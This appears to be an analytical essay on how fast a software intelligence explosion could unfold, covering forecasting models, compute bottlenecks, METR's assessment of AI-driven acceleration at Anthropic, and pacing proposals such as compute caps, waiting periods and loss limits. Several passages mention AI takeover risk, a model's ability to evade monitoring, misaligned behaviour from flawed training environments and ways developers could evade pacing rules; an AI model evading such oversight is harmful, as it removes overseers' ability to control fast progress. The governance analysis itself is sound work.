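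Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software has doubled when it reaches the same capability with half the compute, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If E is all the research done so far and S is the level of software, then S grows in proportion to E^r, and doubling S means multiplying E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

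2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate work and wait for one another. An exponent p, between 0 and 1, accounts for this and changes the factor to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The exponent affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

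| r | Ten doublings if p = 1 | Ten doublings if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,500 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months | 4.1 months |

Taken literally, the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good in a finite time whenever r is above 1. With r at 1.2 and p at 1, that would take about nine months. Any forecast therefore also needs a limit on how good software can get.

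### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated this loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can fully automate AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labor. Three inputs do most of the work:

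- When a company first deploys such AI, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its ceiling.

They drew values at random from these ranges and ran the simulation many times. The evidence behind the ranges is thin. For the initial speed-up, they relied partly on another paper's survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. The model assumes that software accounts for half of all progress, so a fivefold overall speed-up implies a tenfold speed-up in software. They estimated the range for r by comparing past growth in research effort with the resulting gains in efficiency. For the ceiling, they estimated that training could become about four orders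 of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning, and then partly guessed how much further it could go.

They estimated a 60% chance that the loop would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here includes the usual contribution of more hardware, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year unless AI finds a radically different paradigm.

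In a run with middling values, the initial speed-up is 8, r is 1.2, p is 0.5 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, away. The model assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling takes 11 days. r falls a little with each doubling, dropping below 1 after six and reaching zero at the ceiling. The doubling time shrinks to about nine days and then lengthens to two months by the end of the year. Software doubles about 21 times over the year, equivalent to 2.6 years of overall progress in the model. In this run most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback mainly delays the slowdown.

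Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It extrapolates smooth trends, so it leaves out both a radical breakthrough and the chance that current methods stop improving soon after AI automates research. It doesn't describe how AI would improve software. It also assumes that nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons, which could make it overestimate the speed of progress. Holding compute constant could make it underestimate that speed, because companies would probably keep installing chips during the explosion.

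The starting pace may also be too high. A three-month doubling time means a sixteenfold improvement each year, but Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a sixfold improvement. At the sixfold rate, the first doubling would take about 18 days, and fewer doublings would fit into the year. Many skeptics reject a more important assumption, that research labor can keep partly replacing experiment compute without limit.

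### Why a shortage of experiments could stop the loop

Machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they test it, and tests take compute. A million AI researchers can plan their experiments better than a thousand people can, but at some point they will have eliminated most of the wasted compute. After that, each improvement takes more experiments than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down on a fixed set of chips.

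Epoch AI put this argument in economic terms, and Davidson reconstructs it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a formula called a CES production function (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, all relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily labor can replace it. If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit. Only the compute term then remains, so Y can never rise above α^(1/ρ). The table gives this maximum for α = 0.5, along with the value of Y for two particular amounts of labor.

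| ρ | 900 times the labor | 900,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times as fast | 950 times | No maximum |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 107 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 23 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. The study's estimate of how easily labor and capital replace each other corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If ρ is the same for AI research, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software progress only 5.7 times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates of ρ from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

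The maximum also depends on α, the weight on compute. With ρ at −0.4, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the maximum from 5.7 to 20.

A bottleneck need not prevent the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, an 8-fold speed-up from 900 times the labor, is consistent with a ρ between −0.2 and −0.4. Where ρ falls in that range matters more once better software has multiplied the labor by another thousand, because at −0.4 the extra labor adds almost nothing.

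### How far labor can replace compute

Davidson accepts the formula as a starting point but thinks the economic estimates overstate the bottleneck. In the factories economists have studied, the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

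Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson replies that the number of those the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good reply, but AI companies were also hiring quickly in those years, which could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage of large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some of the largest gains appear only at large scale also supports the skeptic's view.

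Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually get around bottlenecks by reorganizing production to rely on whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They could learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the software around a model without training a new one, and only one such approach has to work.

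His other argument is that the economic estimates imply implausibly low maximum speeds. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this mostly on his own judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware at 10–40%. This is consistent with his and Houlden's 60%, which is for three years of progress, a smaller increase of roughly a thousandfold by their conversion.

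*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) tries to measure substitution between compute and researchers in AI companies directly. It uses data on research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and how strongly the companies shifted their spending toward chips indicates how easily one can replace the other. The simplest version of the analysis gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. In the formula, this elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about 0.6 and there is no maximum speed.

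Their other version counts how many experiments of near-frontier size the companies could run, instead of raw compute. Those experiments required more compute as frontier models grew, and the estimated elasticity falls to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra compute. Both estimates rely on little data, from four companies over ten years. They differ because they make different assumptions about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, which is also what Davidson and the skeptics disagree about.

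Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, takes a position between these extremes. In one of his models, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which has no maximum but gives compute nearly half the weight. Making labor five times as productive then makes software progress 2.4 times as fast. He guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers working about five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it was then observing.

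If doubling overall progress takes a 2.5-fold speed-up in software progress, and productivity gains count as extra labor, Anthropic's 40-fold estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.7 and a maximum speed of software progress less than three times today's. Greenblatt thought 40-fold faster labor would do far more than double overall progress.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Some direct evidence came later in 2026, when METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

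The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR settled on about twice the earlier pace, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

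METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the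 current figure is about ten. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

A figure of 10 to 12 fits Greenblatt's estimate much better than Anthropic's earlier 40 does, but it is weak evidence about whether a bottleneck lies ahead. In the CES formula with equal weights, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6 times the labor if ρ is 0, 8 times if it is −0.2, and 11 times if it is −0.4. The estimates are too rough to distinguish these cases. Making progress five times as fast would take 25, 54 and about 1,700 times the labor, respectively. If the bottleneck is as tight as in manufacturing, companies may therefore see little sign of it until they are well into the acceleration.

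This is also a reason for caution about Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and AI reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasts have also been too low in the past. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

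Anthropic's experiment compute did not stay fixed either. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, tripling labor alone makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, but tripling experiment compute as well makes it three times as fast. After allowing for such an increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, rather than at 80%. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve the question, because experiments use chips separately from training runs. If Tadepalli is right, the same AI on a fixed set of chips would have sped up progress considerably less.

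### How much research AI leads, and what it costs in compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) measures how much of the company's own research AI does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous.

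AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Even if the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a tenfold gain in labor would therefore have to come from faster work on tasks that people still lead or share with AI. Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of that year. The last few tasks may take much longer to automate than the first. Also, a Claude model did the grading.

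AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If that 12% was mostly used to run AI researchers, the company could run at most eight times as many on the same chips, and only by giving up every experiment and training run.

That trade-off limits a software explosion in its early stages. In Greenblatt's model, a company that relied only on AI researchers would do best to use 55% of its research compute to run them and 45% for their experiments. Raising the share used to run them from 12% to 55% would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast. A company can make this gain only once, and any further speed-up on the same chips has to come from better software or better-chosen experiments.

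### Getting more from each experiment

A company with a fixed set of chips can still learn more if AI chooses experiments better than people do. If AI got twice as much out of the same experiment compute, the effect would be the same as doubling the compute, which in Greenblatt's model makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain would make progress 2.8 times as fast.

Gains that large would support Davidson's claim that a fixed number of chips doesn't mean a fixed supply of experiments. But further gains would probably get harder to find, because better judgment removes the most wasteful experiments first.

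An advantage in small experiments may also disappear when an idea has to be tested near the scale of a frontier training run, where Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate would apply. A test at that scale would be very expensive, and the companies that could afford one have commercial reasons to keep the result secret.

Outsiders may therefore learn about a bottleneck, or the lack of one, only after the fact. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. The most useful figures would be how fast software is improving, how much labor AI adds and how much compute goes into experiments, all from the same company over the same months. Anthropic has published some of these figures, and METR has seen more of them than it is allowed to describe.

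## What compute rules can do about rapid software progress

If AI starts to improve its own software quickly on chips that a company has already installed, stopping shipments of new chips will have little effect for months. The world's AI compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 36% in four months. If a government blocked every new chip at the start of four months of rapid software progress, a company whose compute grows at that rate would end the period with about a quarter less than it would otherwise have had. A ban on new data centers would do even less, because a site started at the beginning of the period wouldn't open until long after the end.

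Chip controls that have been in force for years affect how many chips each country has when rapid software progress begins. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at nine to one and argues that such an advantage increasingly speeds up research as AI improves. This helps the United States compete with a rival, but it does not slow the leading American company.

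Thresholds on single training runs do apply to that company, but they cover the wrong runs. Patel and Han's largest experiments used 10^19 FLOP, so the compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP would be enough for ten million of them. A company could also use it for 1,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP, each far below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Rules about how a company uses its compute still constrain software progress, because AI researchers and their experiments need chips regardless of where the ideas come from. Several papers proposed such rules under the name "pacing" in the second half of 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for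 pacing.

### Reporting how a company uses its compute

The mildest rule would make companies report how much of their compute goes to AI-led research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research, two of which measure compute directly. One is the distribution of compute across activities, which should shift toward internal inference (running models for the company's own research) as automation increases. The other is the capital share, or compute spending as a percentage of all research spending, which should rise as spending moves from salaries to chips.

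Both are fairly easy for a company to calculate, but the capital share is hard to interpret. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute budget, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the work than before.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of both figures, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the sharp rise at one company that a regulator is looking for. If four companies of equal size each use 12% of their research compute to run AI researchers, and one of them doubles its share, the industry figure rises only from 12% to 15%. A regulator therefore needs frequent reports of each company's own figure.

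Companies also lack a common way of classifying their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have each company log every workload in a database, including the chip-hours used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. The company would sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else, an independent auditor would check them, and the company would publish the totals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on reports like these, even one that never mentions compute, because a company can break almost any restriction by using chips that nobody effectively monitors.

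A company can most easily comply in form only by choosing convenient labels for its work. It can classify an experiment that makes a model reason more reliably as safety research, or describe AI-led work as human-led by putting an employee's name on each job. Auditors would therefore have to read work records and talk to staff as well as add up chip-hours.

Reports alone don't slow software progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues don't give a clear cut-off either.

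### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean would use the reports to enforce a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They give an example of what a company might do with the chips this frees up.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap of about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
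| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap is easier to accept than a shutdown because the company keeps all its chips and can earn more from customers. But its compute for capabilities research falls by a factor of 3.4. In Greenblatt's formula, this slows software progress by a factor of 1.7 if people still do most of the work, because only experiments have less compute. If AI does the work on the same chips, the AI researchers have less compute too, and progress slows by the full factor of 3.4. Progress that would have taken four months would then take more than thirteen. A cap therefore has its greatest effect in a software explosion, although it only slows the feedback loop and doesn't stop it.

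Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

A cap on the share of compute used for experiments also loosens as the company buys chips. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a 19% share will allow as much experiment compute after about 16 months as a 64% share does today. Limits on new chips do little by themselves during a fast episode, but they would prevent this. So would a cap on total experiment compute, measured in chip-hours or FLOP. But better software gets more out of every operation, so the regulator would have to keep lowering that cap to have the same effect. To decide how fast to lower it, the regulator could use another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the yearly fall in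 the compute needed for a given test score.

Under a cap, a company gains a lot by mislabeling research, and it could also pay an outside laboratory to run experiments for it. In a supplement to their proposal, Larsen and Dean concede that the basic logging system wouldn't withstand this pressure. They believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with 19% of its compute allocated to research could do nearly a third more research than it reported.

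### Approving workloads

A cap limits how much research a company does, but a regulator may also want to forbid particular kinds, such as letting agents train their own successors without supervision. Chips would then run only workloads on an approved list. For every job, the company would record a hash of the code and model weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files, and auditors would compare it with the list.

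Checking code against an approved list works well for finished models. In Larsen and Dean's example with a cap, serving customers and screening for misuse take up 62% of the compute, and both use models that seldom change. Auditors could check this work almost automatically and spend their time on the rest. Research code is much harder to check because it changes many times a day and AI now writes most of it. Nobody could approve each version, so the list would have to permit broad categories of experiment, and a developer could fit a forbidden experiment into a permitted category.

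Random checks may work less well for chip-hours than for a chip registry because unapproved work can be hard to recognize. An auditor who looks at an hour of work may see only a model answering questions about chip usage or training data, which could be a customer's ordinary request or the company's own research under a customer's name. Some business customers also have contracts that bar the company from keeping their data, so there may be no text to check.

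An outside organization with staff inside the company could verify compliance with a domestic rule. A rival government would want stronger proof, from monitors attached to the chips, but those monitors are still years from being ready.

### Amodei's speed limit

A waiting period would let a company train a new model but not immediately use it to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes this as a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. His other four principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and pacing in general. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

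Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model starts work on its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, The Straits Times reported on November 30 (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). He says that even a short wait prevents an immediate start, and that the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security work isn't far enough along.

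The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. The three internal models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November, are roughly six weeks apart. If each generation can start only when the previous one is available for research, a 14-day wait makes the cycle a third longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it 2.4 to 3.1 times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

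A waiting period matters more as progress accelerates. If a generation would otherwise take ten days, a 14-day wait more than doubles that time. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however good the AI becomes. A cap on compute doesn't set a maximum number of generations, but it takes effect immediately, while a waiting period does nothing until the next model is ready. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

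To enforce the wait, someone has to record when each model finished training and which models the company's researchers and agents are using. A developer could get around it in several ways:

- It could describe a much better model as an update to an old one, so that the clock never starts.
- It could stop training early to start the clock, then improve the model further while it waits.
- It could have the new model write training data or tools "for safety research" and let the old model use them.
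- If the rule covered only internal use, it could release the model to customers and let its researchers use the public version.

A definition based on capability addresses the first two loopholes. elifland and romeo suggest letting a company do research only with AI no more capable than what it had a given number of months earlier. A variant freezes the permitted level altogether. Applying the same delay to customers closes the last loophole, but the company would lose revenue.

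Amodei relies mostly on embedded evaluators for verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began his campaign, he asks every frontier company to give outsiders such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's government powers and can only report what it finds.

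### Pachocki's limits on loss and Kaplan's objections

Jakub Pachocki's common limits would apply to the model instead of the chips. The formula for pretraining loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(x_i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity is 2, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

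OpenAI's case for loss starts from Pachocki's view that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a single, simpler process, in which a model learns to compress a very large body of data. He thinks surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression. Loss could therefore serve as a common measure of general intelligence, however much of the development AI does itself.

Pachocki also expects more transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and companies may not be testing for them. Nobody has to predict these capabilities to set a limit on loss. Developers could cross the limit once they had, for example, a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's models would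 pass through that range in about seven weeks at the rate its loss has fallen since February 2026, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on a model's loss remains effective as methods improve. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, called a loss limit much better than a limit on compute alone.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable but has a higher loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

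Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make their loss look worse. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays a related worry that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

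*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives some evidence on how much the first drawback matters. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75% of the usual speed). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers fully, since companies under a cap would put much more effort into the later stages of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become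 superhuman AI researchers with further training.

Auditors could easily spot crude attempts to game the measure, but subtle ones would be hard to detect. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly improves. But a company might have legitimate reasons to train on something other than predicting the next token, and in that case it isn't clear what counts as cheating.

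Even if companies report losses honestly, the figures need a common scale to be comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one company's system used 30% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.70 would appear as 0.54 even though the model predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss per character instead of per token fixes this, and OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it wouldn't be hard.

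Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their examples suggest. Pachocki wrote that the limits should be based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most for a software explosion, because a company that obeys a limit on models can keep discovering better algorithms. If it later leaves the agreement, or someone steals the algorithms, progress can jump. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues rank a limit on loss below other pacing proposals, though they still favor one.

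### What has to be in place beforehand

As in any fast takeoff, governments would have no time to write the rules once the episode had begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on an assessment with the company's full cooperation. If evaluators started a similar assessment on the first day of a four-month episode and took just as long, they would report with about six weeks left. Agreements between competitors may also need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, as Amodei notes. On this view, the outcome depends on what was arranged beforehand. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects policymakers to try to slow AI sooner or later, and warns that they will use a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a good one. In an emergency, that could mean shutting down whole data centers and cutting off every customer who depends on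 them.

One can also argue that a software explosion is the easiest case for compute governance, because it needs enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and their experiments. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a few well-known companies, which already keep records of what their chips do, instead of looking for smuggled racks or thousands of small clusters. METR needed only a handful of people for its assessment.

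The second argument is right about the cost of monitoring, which strengthens the case for acting early. A regulator can know where a cluster is without knowing what it is computing, so the access, logs and legal power to stop a run must already be in place when rapid software progress begins. The advantage of concentrated compute also shrinks as software improves. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, 100 chips could do what 100,000 did at the start, and anyone who obtained the new methods could continue the work on a cluster that no regulator knows about.

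Arrangements made in advance would work best if they tightened automatically. For example, a law could extend the waiting period from 14 days to 90 once software progress passed a set speed. The trigger would need data that arrive quickly. A capability index shows a change of pace only after several new models, and by then most of a short burst of progress may be over, but a company can check its compute logs every day.

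## Compute restrictions in quantitative models of AI progress

How long a compute restriction delays AI progress depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. In some forecasting models, when compute growth slows, progress slows in proportion. In others, AI researchers make up for much of the missing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out the proportional case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

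### From compute growth to longer tasks

These quantitative models forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates it by giving AI agents more than a hundred software tasks, fitting a curve of their success rate against the time a human expert needs for each task, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

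Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E experiment compute and A algorithmic efficiency. Each g below is a logarithmic growth rate, so if a quantity grows fourfold a year, halving its g means it grows twofold a year.

1. The horizon depends on effective training compute, Y = F(A·C). Its growth rate is therefore g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
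2. Algorithms improve through experiments, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ. Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β.
3. For g_A to settle at a constant rate, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. That means λ·g_E = β·g_A, or g_A = (λ/β)·g_E.
4. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, then g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g.
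5. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Because the second step leaves out researchers, g_A falls toward zero if experiment compute stops growing, no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. This rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result holds only until such an explosion begins.

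The third step describes the long-run pace of algorithmic progress, which takes time to reach. Suppose β and λ are both 1 and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year. If a government then froze experiment compute, algorithms would still improve 2.25-fold in the first year. By the end of that year, their growth rate g_A would have fallen by about 56%, from 1.25 to 0.56. A restriction that starts a few months before a dangerous capability arrives will therefore achieve much less than the long-run reduction given by the final formula.

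### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share training methods but differ in compute, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did so over about four orders of magnitude. After adjusting for each family's average level on each benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Llama's larger models having trained on the same amount of text as its smaller ones.

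The slope, γ, is about 0.45, so multiplying training compute by ten makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The slope also implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. That is almost as wide as the range of estimates from other methods.

The evidence is thin because it comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay progress more, because each further gain in the time horizon takes more compute than the last.

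### The forecasts and what happened next

Under OpenAI's spending plan, as reported in September 2025, its compute would grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that, under this plan, AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the historical trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening line, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

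The formula treats a regulator's cap and a company's budget the same way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute growth will slow even without regulation, because investors are unsure of their returns and larger projects take longer from start to deployment. If so, a later restriction would reduce growth by less than the past trend suggests.

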